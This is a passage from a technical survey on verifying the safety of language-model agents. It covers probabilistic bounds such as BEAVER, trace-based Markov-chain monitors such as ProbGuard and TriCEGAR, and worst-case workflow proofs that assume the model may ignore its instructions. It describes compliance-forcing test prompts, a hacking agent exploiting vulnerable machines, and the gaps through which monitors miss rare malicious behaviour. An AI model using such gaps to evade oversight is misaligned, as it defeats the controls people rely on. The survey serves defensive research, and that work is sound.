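For example, a model might write commands of exactly two tokens. The first token is "list" with probability 0.9 and "delete" with probability 0.1. After "list", the second token is "logs" with probability 0.7 and "files" with probability 0.3. After "delete", it is "logs" with probability 0.8 and "files" with probability 0.2. The only forbidden command is "delete files".

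| Step | Leaf | Probability | Action | Lower bound on violation | Upper bound on violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1 | Expand | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | list | 0.9 | Expand | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | list logs | 0.63 | Passes | 0 | 0.37 |
| 4 | list files | 0.27 | Passes | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | delete | 0.1 | Expand | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | delete logs | 0.08 | Passes | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | delete files | 0.02 | Fails | 0.02 | 0.02 |

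We could stop after any row and still have valid bounds. After step 4, for instance, we know the probability of a violation is at most 0.10, although the model has not yet run on "delete".

The bounds are sound because, at every step, each possible response is either a leaf of the tree or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf. The continuations of an unfinished leaf have the same total probability as the leaf, provided that responses always end, which a length limit ensures. The probability of a violation is therefore at least $V$ and at most $V + U$. Expanding a leaf leaves both bounds unchanged, because its children's probabilities add up to its own. Checking a response removes its probability from $U$, so the bounds can only move closer together.

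BEAVER has to expand only a small part of the full chain, because few partial responses are likely. Partial responses of the same length have probabilities that add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can have a probability above $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER needs at most 32,000 forward passes, however many parameters the model has. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no order of expansion reaches the tolerance in fewer passes than taking the most probable partial response first. Any order has to expand every partial response with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and this one expands no others.

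However, the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf, not their total. If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, then after 1,023 forward passes the tree contains 1,024 partial responses of ten tokens. Each has a probability just under 0.001, so BEAVER stops. If the responses are longer than ten tokens and the oracle can only check complete responses, the bounds are still 0 and 1.

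A vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens, so in practice BEAVER adds at most the 500 most probable children of each leaf. It counts the probability of the others as unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks of 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined a request with instructions designed to make the model comply, such as a claim that refusing is not an option. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table combines the results for all five models, so each row covers 1,500 cases.

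| Violation | Longest response | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking an email address | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

BEAVER left almost half of the code cases undecided, because there are many ways to continue a program and most of them are individually unlikely. Two Qwen3 models accounted for 216 of the 218 safe results on toxicity. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, and running 32 prompts at a time, a single graphics processor could finish 300 in under 25 minutes. (The largest model needed two processors.)

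On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. The ratio was 1.2 on code, and the two methods were practically equal on email addresses. The sampling method draws random responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are therefore also worst-case, but they tighten slowly when no single response is likely.

An ordinary statistical test would have been a much stronger baseline. BEAVER's 2,500 forward passes are enough to sample 78 responses of 32 tokens each. If the true rate of toxic responses were 10% or less, the chance that at least half of the sample would be toxic is below one in a trillion. So for prompts that usually produce toxic text, BEAVER mainly removes an already tiny chance of error.

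Certifying safety is harder, and a 10% limit is very lenient. To prove that at most one response in 1,000 breaks the rule, BEAVER would have to reduce the unresolved probability to 0.001 or less. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how fast it falls for the smallest model on the code task:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average unresolved probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
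| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

If this trend continued, reaching an average of 0.001 would take more than 100 billion forward passes per prompt. About 3,000 sampled responses without a violation would establish the same limit with 95% confidence, using fewer than 100,000 passes. A worst-case guarantee at this level would therefore take about a million times as many passes as a statistical one.

The bounds hold for one set of weights, one prompt and the model's unmodified probabilities. Products often sharpen these probabilities to make the output less random, and bounding the sharpened output would require a separate analysis. The proof also treats the computed probabilities as exact, but Wadhwa and colleagues report small differences between runs on the same model.

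They treat the 300 prompts as a random sample from a much larger set and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task are risky, with 95% confidence. The result for each prompt is worst-case, but generalizing from the sample to the larger set is statistical. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

Models that reason before answering are harder to bound, because their reasoning is usually far longer than 32 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and bound only the answer that follows it. On the code task, when the reasoning contained a draft that passed the oracle, the answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the examples they inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line. The oracle also checks code by matching known patterns,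 so code that passes may still be insecure.

### Searching only for violations

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tree but computes only a lower bound on the probability of harm. The bound is the total probability of the harmful responses found so far. Any harmful responses the search misses would only add to that total, so the bound is sound whichever heuristic guides the search.

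The search uses the model's internal activations. It averages the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then expands partial responses that are likely and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the bound remains valid.

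In one test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named certain chemicals. Ordinary sampling and the guided search could each generate 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers, and at one setting it bounded their probability above by 0.049 with 95% confidence. At the same setting, the guided search proved that the probability was at least $6\times10^{-7}$. Harmful answers were therefore possible, but the two bounds on their probability were nearly five orders of magnitude apart.

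The second phase of the published pseudocode never removes a harmful response after counting it, so a literal implementation could count the same probability again. The actual code presumably avoids this, since the bound is valid only if each response counts once.

A lower bound like this can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task for two models. On toxicity, the method certified no prompts as safe, and it certified 6 as risky for one model and 20 for the other, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. The comparison used the 10% limit, which favours BEAVER's search for likely responses. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for violations far too rare for sampling to find.

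### From one text to a set of texts

Both tools run the model on one exact text at a time. A finite abstraction needs bounds that cover many texts at once, because each abstract state stands for many concrete ones. If an abstract state were "the user has sent an email", the bounds on the model's next token would have to hold for every possible email. For small controllers, Bacci and Parker used a mixed-integer program to compute bounds that hold for every concrete state in an abstract one.

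That program represented layers of ReLU neurons. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain softmax and LayerNorm, a step that rescales the numbers in each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that linear constraints can't represent either exactly, because they involve exponentials and division. The usual replacement is bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and works through the network layer by layer to compute limits on the output. These limits are sound because they contain every possible output, but they may be too wide to prove anything.

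The bounds widen mainly because the calculation discards information about how quantities depend on each other. Suppose $q$ lies between 1 and 2, and $k$ is always $3-q$. Their product lies between 2 and 2.25. If we keep only the ranges, $k$ also lies between 1 and 2, and the product appears to lie between 1 and 4. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies such products as a main difficulty in transformers, because the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others, multiplies varying quantities throughout the network.

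Softmax on its own has become easier to bound. Attention uses it to turn scores into weights, then takes a weighted average of values. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show how to find the exact maximum of that average when each score may lie anywhere in its own range. The method sorts the tokens by value, gives those above a cut-off their highest score and the others their lowest, and tries each cut-off. They prove that no sound method can do better from the score ranges alone, so any improvement has to use the links between scores. Their experiments used small image classifiers, not language models.

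In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep some of these links by using polynomials instead of plain ranges, and they apply the method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They let every number in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, vary by 0.002 and checked whether the most probable next token could change. They could certify that this token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, but for only 20 of the 50 when they included the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

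Even these 20 results are not fully proved. The method approximates the network by a linear function, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the error by sampling, then double that estimate. They also prove a limit on the error, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. They describe their certificates as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. By the definitions used here, though, certificates that rely on a sampled error are estimates, even with a safety factor. Their results for attention in the first layer don't require sampling the error.

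Larger models are much harder to bound. One attempt on a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 tried to certify only which token gets the most attention in the second layer. It succeeded in 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input. BEAVER can handle models with 70 billion parameters because it only has to run the model, not bound it over a region of inputs.

The small size of the certified region is an even greater obstacle. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 in the embedding is only 3% to 7% of what it takes to replace a token with its nearest neighbour, so the original is the only real text in the region. A robustness result of this kind therefore gives no information about what the model does with a different email.

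A box describes a set of car states well, because every number between 10 and 12 metres is a possible gap and nearby gaps usually have similar consequences. Texts have neither property. "Delete the file" and "Don't delete the file" differ by one word but require opposite actions. A box containing the embeddings of both would also contain countless points that aren't text, and the bounds would have to cover all of them. Texts also vary in length, and adding a word near the beginning moves everything after it to a new position.

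Zhang and colleagues also tried a region that contains several real texts, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. They used it to study attention in the first layer of a very small model. But if we care about only those five sentences, we can run the model on each of them.

Running BEAVER on every possible text is workable when the set is small. If a tool can return only 20 different messages, we can run BEAVER on the context that results from each one and use the lowest and highest bounds for the whole abstract state. But five such messages in a row can form 3.2 million sequences. At about 4.5 seconds per prompt, BEAVER would need more than five months on one graphics processor to cover them, even without counting the different responses the model might write between messages. An email of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible versions, which is too many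 to list. For a set that large, the only interval we can currently guarantee for each token's probability is 0 to 1.

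## What has model checking of language-model agents shown so far?

We can't list every text that a language model might receive, but in a small game each state can produce just one prompt, and there may be few enough prompts to try them all. For larger tasks, researchers record an agent at work, sort its steps into abstract states and fit a Markov chain or an MDP to the recordings. This works for almost any agent, but nothing guarantees that the agent will keep to the recorded behaviour.

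### Asking the model in every state

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that checks a language model on a task already written as an MDP. The tool turns the initial state into a prompt, asks the language model what to do and parses the answer into an action. It then adds every state the action can lead to and repeats the process for each new state. When no new states appear, the result is a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability of failure.

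They tried this on three small tasks:

- **Taxi.** A car on a grid has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out.
- **Frozen lake.** An agent crosses a four-by-four grid with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.
- **Stock market.** A trader buys, sells or holds shares, and fails by losing all its money and shares.

The language models were small open ones that run on a single computer. The table gives failure probabilities for them and for policies trained by conventional deep reinforcement learning.

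| Controller | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | Timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional policy | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These numbers are exact because each state in the chain represents a single state of the task, not a group of them. But a failure probability of zero doesn't always mean that the model played well. Mistral's chain for the frozen lake has only four states. These must be the top row, because it is the only set of four squares that includes the start and that an agent can be sure of staying in. To be sure of staying there, the agent must always try to move up into the wall. So Mistral never falls into a hole, but it never reaches the goal either.

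The largest analysis that finished was Llama's on the stock market, which covered 691 states in 678 seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake and reached the five-hour limit on the stock market.

The result is a worst-case guarantee for only one specific controller, which consists of one model, one prompt template, one parser and fixed random seeds. The seeds ensure that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. With other seeds, it might choose other actions and produce a different chain. Gross and colleagues couldn't include the model's randomness because Ollama, the program that ran the models, didn't provide token probabilities. With them, BEAVER's tree search could bound the probability of each one-word answer, giving an interval Markov chain.

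The other restriction, that the agent has no memory, is harder to remove. Each prompt describes only the current state of the task. An agent that also reads its own history can act differently each time it returns to the same state, so every history needs its own state in the chain. With two possible outcomes per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps. At one query per second, querying the agent on those histories alone would take 12 days.

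### Learning a model while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a Markov decision process (MDP) from what an agent does. A developer lists the abstract states and actions in a configuration file and adds a function call to the agent's code that reports each transition. AgentGuard uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities and updates them as the agent works. It regularly uses the model checker Storm to compute quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps to completion.

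Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Koohestani describes what AgentGuard could learn about such an agent but doesn't measure how accurate AgentGuard's predictions are. Koohestani also notes that this kind of monitoring can't prove anything about paths the agent hasn't taken.

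*AgentGuard* requires the developer to choose the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) chooses them automatically, using a decision tree. Before and after each tool call, the system records variables such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then finds the yes-or-no question about these variables that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. For example, if the agent always reads a file next when it has written none so far, and always writes one otherwise, the question "has it written any files?" removes all uncertainty about the next tool. The system keeps splitting the branches in this way, and the final branches are the abstract states.

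Like Bacci and Parker's cross-entropy rule, this criterion depends on how the agent acts but not on which situations are dangerous. If the agent's next step is "delete file" in two situations, the criterion gives no basis for separating them in the tree, even if one file is a temporary copy and the other is the only backup.

Koohestani and colleagues estimate transition probabilities from raw frequencies in the log and treat any transition that isn't in the log as impossible. Their tool uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure, which they describe as conservative indicators of risk. But both numbers are best cases. The choices in this MDP are the agent's tools, so the minimum failure probability is what an agent would achieve if it always picked the safest tool. Suppose one tool fails with probability 0.01 and another with probability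 0.9, and the agent picks the second 80% of the time. The minimum failure probability is 0.01, but the agent fails 72% of the time. A cautious monitor would use the maximum, which is 0.9, or weight the tools by how often the agent uses them.

The name TriCEGAR refers to counterexample-guided refinement, but the prototype doesn't yet include the probabilistic refinement loop. Koohestani and colleagues plan a loop that, unlike Clarke's, treats a counterexample as spurious if no recorded trace supports it, even if the concrete system could follow it. A real but rare failure could therefore count as spurious, and the next refinement might remove it from the model.

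They acknowledge that if the finite model satisfies a property, it follows only that all the observed traces do. For a property such as "never delete a backup", we could learn as much by searching the log.

Their example uses 1,000 synthetic traces of an agent reading and writing files, and 1,000 more with anomalies added, such as extremely long runs or an unusual balance of reads and writes. The system multiplies the probabilities of a run's transitions and flags the run if the product is unusually low. It detected unusual lengths and balances, but raised many false alarms about balance. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some abstract states cover too many different situations, a problem that the missing refinement step should correct.

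### Predicting danger during a run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) groups states by a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, which an expert writes down. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. For a household robot that mustn't leave a stove unattended, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination.

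The transition probabilities come from recorded runs, with one imaginary observation added for every transition that the expert allows:

$$\hat P(s_j\,|\,s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of recorded steps from state $s_i$, $n_{ij}$ is how many of them led to $s_j$, and $k_i$ is the number of allowed next states. This method, called Laplace smoothing, gives unobserved transitions a nonzero probability, but it doesn't give an upper bound on their true probability. If 30 recorded steps from a state with eight allowed next states never led to a particular one of them, smoothing gives that transition a probability of 1/38, or about 0.026. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier, the true probability could be as high as 0.095 at 95% confidence.

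For each abstract state, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe. While the agent is running, the monitor looks up the probability for the agent's current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold. For a rule with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini as it carried out household tasks. They fitted a chain to 30 runs of each task. The monitor intervened by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt.

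| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at random would leave about two unsafe runs for every three completed tasks. Stopping them at a threshold of 0.9 lowers this to one for every four, so the chain does help to tell dangerous runs from harmless ones. But most of the stopped runs would otherwise have been completed. Warning the agent instead of stopping it keeps far more of the completed tasks and still prevents about two thirds of the unsafe runs.

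ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on safe runs. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

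### How many traces would a guarantee need?

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the monitor's predictions. If the recordings contain enough visits to every abstract state, the predicted probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with confidence $1-\delta$. The required number of visits grows with $B^2$, where $B$ measures how much a small error in the transition probabilities can change the predicted probability.

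For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. In the driving scenarios, $B$ is between $10^7$ and $10^8$, which multiplies the requirement by more than $10^{14}$. The car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so the result depends on a few very rare transitions, and a tiny error in their probabilities can change it completely.

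For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore drop the smoothing and accept a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored safety property. This guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 traces. Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 as the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence by counting failures, without any chain. The experiments used 30 traces per scenario, for which the same inequality gives a margin of 0.25. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify the models.

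Even with enough traces, the theorem assumes that the agent's real behaviour is a Markov chain on the chosen abstract states, and that the expert hasn't ruled out a transition that can happen. The guarantee accounts for sampling error but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

### Finding the states in the recordings

ProbGuard needs an expert who knows which conditions matter. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes TraceToChain, which finds the states automatically. It describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each cluster becomes an abstract state. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. TraceToChain estimates the probabilities with Laplace smoothing, as ProbGuard does.

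The resulting chain gives the probability that the agent succeeds within $d$ steps:

$$R(d)=\pi\,(I+Q+Q^2+\dots+Q^{d-1})\,r,$$

where $\pi$ is the starting distribution, $Q$ contains the transition probabilities between the intermediate states, and $r$ contains the probability of moving from each of them directly to success. If there is just one intermediate state, from which the agent succeeds with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise continues, the chance of success is 0.54 within ten steps and 0.67 in the end.

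Tran-Truong and Le tested this on seven sets of 400 synthetic traces. Each set is named after a real agent design, such as ReAct, AutoGPT or BabyAGI, but its traces came from a known Markov chain, with noise added to the features. They fitted a new chain to half of each set and compared its predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed values of $R(d)$ never differed by more than 0.053. Sampling error alone could produce a gap that large with only 200 test traces, so the method recovered these chains about as well as the data allowed.

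The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when one exists. Tran-Truong and Le leave to future work the test of whether real agents behave like Markov chains, which would use recordings from SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs) and τ-bench (serving customers with the help of tools).

ProbGuard and TraceToChain both assign a step to an abstract state regardless of what came before it. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) takes earlier steps into account. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and the responses to them into categories, such as "discovered an exploitable setting". The Alergia algorithm then arranges the sequences of categories in a tree and merges points that tend to be followed by similar sequences. Two steps in the same category can therefore belong to different states if the agent behaves differently afterwards.

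One study recorded 20 runs of a hacking agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. On one machine, a command revealed a security hole, and in the Markov chain built from the runs, the agent exploited it immediately only 30% of the time. Even if that figure is based on all 20 runs, its 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%. Another chain has 57 states but comes from at most 400 recorded steps, or about seven visits per state on average.

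With so little data, Alergia may also merge points that differ greatly. Under its usual test at the 5% level, it can merge two points with ten visits each even if a given step follows one of them once and the other nine times.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the chains to explain what the agent does and to teach weaker models. A model with 14 billion parameters took full control of a machine in 1 of 60 attempts without help, and in 23 of 60 when it received a hint from the chain at each step. The researchers leave model checking the chains to future work.

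None of the five trace-based systems has yet produced a guarantee about a real language-model agent:

| System | Abstract states | Transition probabilities | Test data | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | No grouping | Known from the task | Three small tasks | Worst-case guarantee, for fixed seeds and prompts |
| AgentGuard | The developer's definitions | Observed frequencies | A software-repair agent, as an illustration | Estimate |
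| TriCEGAR | A decision tree that predicts the next tool | Observed frequencies | 2,000 synthetic traces | Estimate |
| ProbGuard | An expert's safety conditions | Smoothed frequencies for household tasks, plain ones for driving | 30 traces per task or scenario | Estimate; a statistical guarantee would need more traces and a correct Markov assumption |
| TraceToChain | Clusters of similar steps | Smoothed frequencies | 2,800 synthetic traces | Estimate, with intervals that assume the chain is right |
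| ATLAS | Categories from a language model, split by what follows | Observed frequencies | 20 runs on each of 12 machines | Estimate |

### Testing for memory and fit

All five fitted models assume that the next step depends only on the current abstract state (and, in an MDP, the chosen action). TraceToChain includes two tests of this assumption.

One test asks whether the previous state matters too. Suppose a coding agent's tests pass 90% of the time if it has just edited a file and 30% of the time if it has just searched for one. An ordinary, or first-order, chain has one state for running the tests and mixes the two rates. A second-order chain keeps a separate rate for each pair of previous and current states. It always fits the recorded data at least as well, because it has more probabilities to adjust, so a fair comparison has to penalise it for them. The Akaike information criterion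 (AIC) does this:

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ell,$$

where $k$ is the number of free probabilities and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the chain fits the data. TraceToChain accepts the first-order chain if it has the lower AIC. With five intermediate states and two outcomes, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain has 150. The second-order chain therefore wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120, which a real dependence may not do in a small set of traces.

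The other test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs take in the recordings and in the fitted chain. For each number of steps, it compares the share of successful runs that have finished by then. The chain fails if the largest difference between the two shares is too big to plausibly be due to chance.

To check the tests, Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces from second-order chains. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none, while the AIC comparison rejected all 15, so TraceToChain requires a chain to pass both. It correctly accepted all 30 sets generated from first-order chains.

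The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also leaves out failed runs. A chain that predicts a 60% success rate when only 40% of runs succeed can still pass if it accurately predicts how long the successful runs take.

Passing both tests doesn't make the abstraction sound, because a sound abstraction has to cover every concrete state and the tests can only detect a poor fit to the recorded data. If one run in 1,000 contains a malicious instruction that changes the agent's behaviour, a set of 400 traces has a 67% chance of containing no such run, in which case no test on those traces could reveal the problem.

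An agent's behaviour can also depend on what happened more than one step earlier. In the earlier example of an agent with a steady and a fragile mode, both modes share one abstract state, so the previous state is the same in either mode and adding it to the model doesn't help distinguish them.

Running the same task several times can reveal some of these hidden differences. If a chain gives a success probability of 0.5 and the runs are independent, three attempts should all succeed 12.5% of the time. If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the other half, all three succeed 50% of the time. Tran-Truong and Le prove that a hidden condition shared by all the attempts can only raise the probability that all of them succeed and lower the probability that at least one does. They suggest comparing the observed and predicted rates as a diagnostic, but this comparison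 isn't one of the two tests a chain has to pass.

### A loop between a model and a verifier

Some Markov chains for language-model systems are based on assumptions instead of recordings. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a language model writes a program and a verifier checks it. They assume four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding conditions that hold throughout each of the program's loops, and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, and the system repeats the stage until it succeeds.

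One stage takes $1/\delta$ attempts on average, so all four take $4/\delta$. With $\delta=0.5$, for example, the average is eight attempts. If $\delta$ is above zero, the loop ends with probability 1.

Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, with averages within 1% of this formula. In each trial, they drew four random numbers from the assumed distribution and added them. The trials took about a tenth of a second in total and used no language model or verifier. They therefore confirm the arithmetic but not the assumption that real systems behave this way. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

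Their formula for setting time limits is also wrong. It bounds the probability of needing more than $k$ attempts by a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$. For $\delta=0.5$ and $k=4$, the bound is at most 0.5. The loop finishes within four attempts only if every attempt succeeds, which has a probability of 1/16, so the true value is 15/16. The correct formula adds up the probabilities of having at most three successes in $k$ attempts:

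$$\Pr(\text{more than } k \text{ attempts})=\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{k}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{k-i}.$$

More seriously, a single $\delta$ does not capture the differences between programs. Suppose the model completes each stage with probability 0.8 for easy programs and 0.2 for hard ones, and half of the programs are hard. Using the average success rate of 0.5 gives an expected eight attempts. But easy programs take five attempts on average and hard ones take 20, so the overall average is 12.5. If the model can never complete one of the stages for some programs, the loop never ends for those programs.

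$4/\delta$ would be a valid upper bound on the average if $\delta$ were no higher than the true success probability for every program, at every stage and after any number of failed attempts. Dantas and colleagues collect success rates from 0.36 to 0.88 from other studies, but we can't use these as $\delta$ because they are averages over many different problems.

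## What can be guaranteed if the language model may do anything?

Many agents run inside a program that determines which actions the language model can take at each point. Suppose we let the model choose any of these actions with any probability, so that every action gets the interval from 0 to 1. The resulting abstraction is the coarsest possible, and it covers every language model and every prompt. We can use it to prove that some failures are impossible whatever the model chooses, but not to predict what a particular model will do.

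### Any choice, with any probability

Suppose the program offers three actions, after which the highest possible failure probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.7. If the model may choose among them with any probabilities, the highest overall failure probability is a weighted average of these numbers. It is at most 0.7, when the model always picks the third action. So allowing each action's probability to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 gives the same bound as an ordinary MDP in which an adversary makes every choice.

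A worst-case bound on an MDP holds for every strategy, as *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) notes. A strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the bound holds even if the model's behaviour depends on earlier steps or on a malicious email it has just read. Hidden modes can make a chain fitted to traces inaccurate, but they don't invalidate this bound.

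If nothing outside the model is random either, the maximum failure probability is 1 when an adversary can reach an unsafe state and 0 when it can't. An ordinary graph search is enough to find out which.

### A refund that needs approval

Suppose a company uses a language model to handle refund requests, and its program has five steps:

- **Assess.** The model reads the request and chooses to look up the order, ask for a review or reply.
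- **Look up.** The program fetches the order and returns to "assess".
- **Review.** A person approves the refund, which leads to "pay", or rejects it, which leads back to "assess".
- **Pay.** The program sends the money and moves on to "reply".
- **Reply.** The model writes to the customer and the run ends.

The policy is that every payment needs its own approval. We can write this as an automaton with three states: "none" (there is no unused approval), "approved" and "violated". An approval moves the automaton from "none" to "approved". A payment in "approved" uses up the approval and moves the automaton back to "none". A payment in "none" moves it to "violated", where it stays.

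To check the policy, we combine the workflow and the automaton into a product graph, in which each state pairs a step with an automaton state. There are 15 possible pairs. A search that starts at "assess, none" reaches only five:

| Current pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| assess, none | look up, none; review, none; reply, none |
| look up, none | assess, none |
| review, none | pay, approved; assess, none |
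| pay, approved | reply, none |
| reply, none | (end) |

None of them contains "violated", so the policy holds for any model and any prompt, however often the model goes round the loop.

Now a developer adds an edge from "assess" to "pay", so that small refunds can skip the review. The prompt tells the model to use it only for refunds under £20. The search finds this path:

assess, none → pay, none → violated

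The instruction doesn't help, because the analysis includes the case where the model ignores it. If the program itself checked the amount before opening the new edge, we could prove a weaker policy, that every payment of £20 or more has an approval.

Suppose the developer instead adds an edge from "pay" back to "pay", to retry when the payment service doesn't respond. The search now finds a longer path:

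assess, none → review, none → pay, approved → pay, none → violated

Every route to a payment still passes through the reviewer, but one approval can now lead to two payments. Checking only that a review comes before the first payment would miss this.

The same approach gives probabilities when something outside the model is random. Suppose a request is fraudulent, and the reviewer wrongly approves it with probability at most 0.01 each time. In the original workflow, the model can resubmit a rejected request forever, so the maximum probability of a wrong payment is 1. If the program allows only three reviews per request, the maximum falls to $1-0.99^3$, or about 0.03. This bound holds for every language model, provided none of its messages can raise the reviewer's error rate above 0.01.

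### Keeping the model inside the graph

These proofs apply to the real agent only if the program enforces the graph. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a real program does this. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the language model as a procedure with no body. The proof must therefore hold for any action of the permitted type that the procedure could return.

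Their theorem compares the program with a simpler abstract model that is safe for every sequence of actions. If each step of the program matches a step of the abstract model with the same action, and safety carries over between matching steps, then the program is safe. For the deployed agent, they also assume that it can affect the outside world only through the checked interface.

They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

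Language models wrote the specifications and proofs from a template, which caused a problem when the template didn't fit the workflow. Models that could see the program's source code left one of the template's fields empty. The policy for that field was then true of every run because there was nothing to check, and the proof passed all the automatic quality tests.

An agent can also act through scripts, which may have effects that the model never requested separately. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) considers packages of instructions and scripts that a model can use. Metere proposes computing a set that contains every effect each script could have, and checking it against the package's declared permissions. A type checker does the same for the model's own tool calls. With ten permitted kinds of effect, plus a forbidden call as an eleventh option, eight calls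 can form $11^8$, or about 214 million, sequences. Metere regards this as few enough to check exhaustively.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also places no restrictions on the model's answers. It proves noninterference, a property concerning where information can flow, for every agent written in a small programming language.

### Checking workflows in existing frameworks

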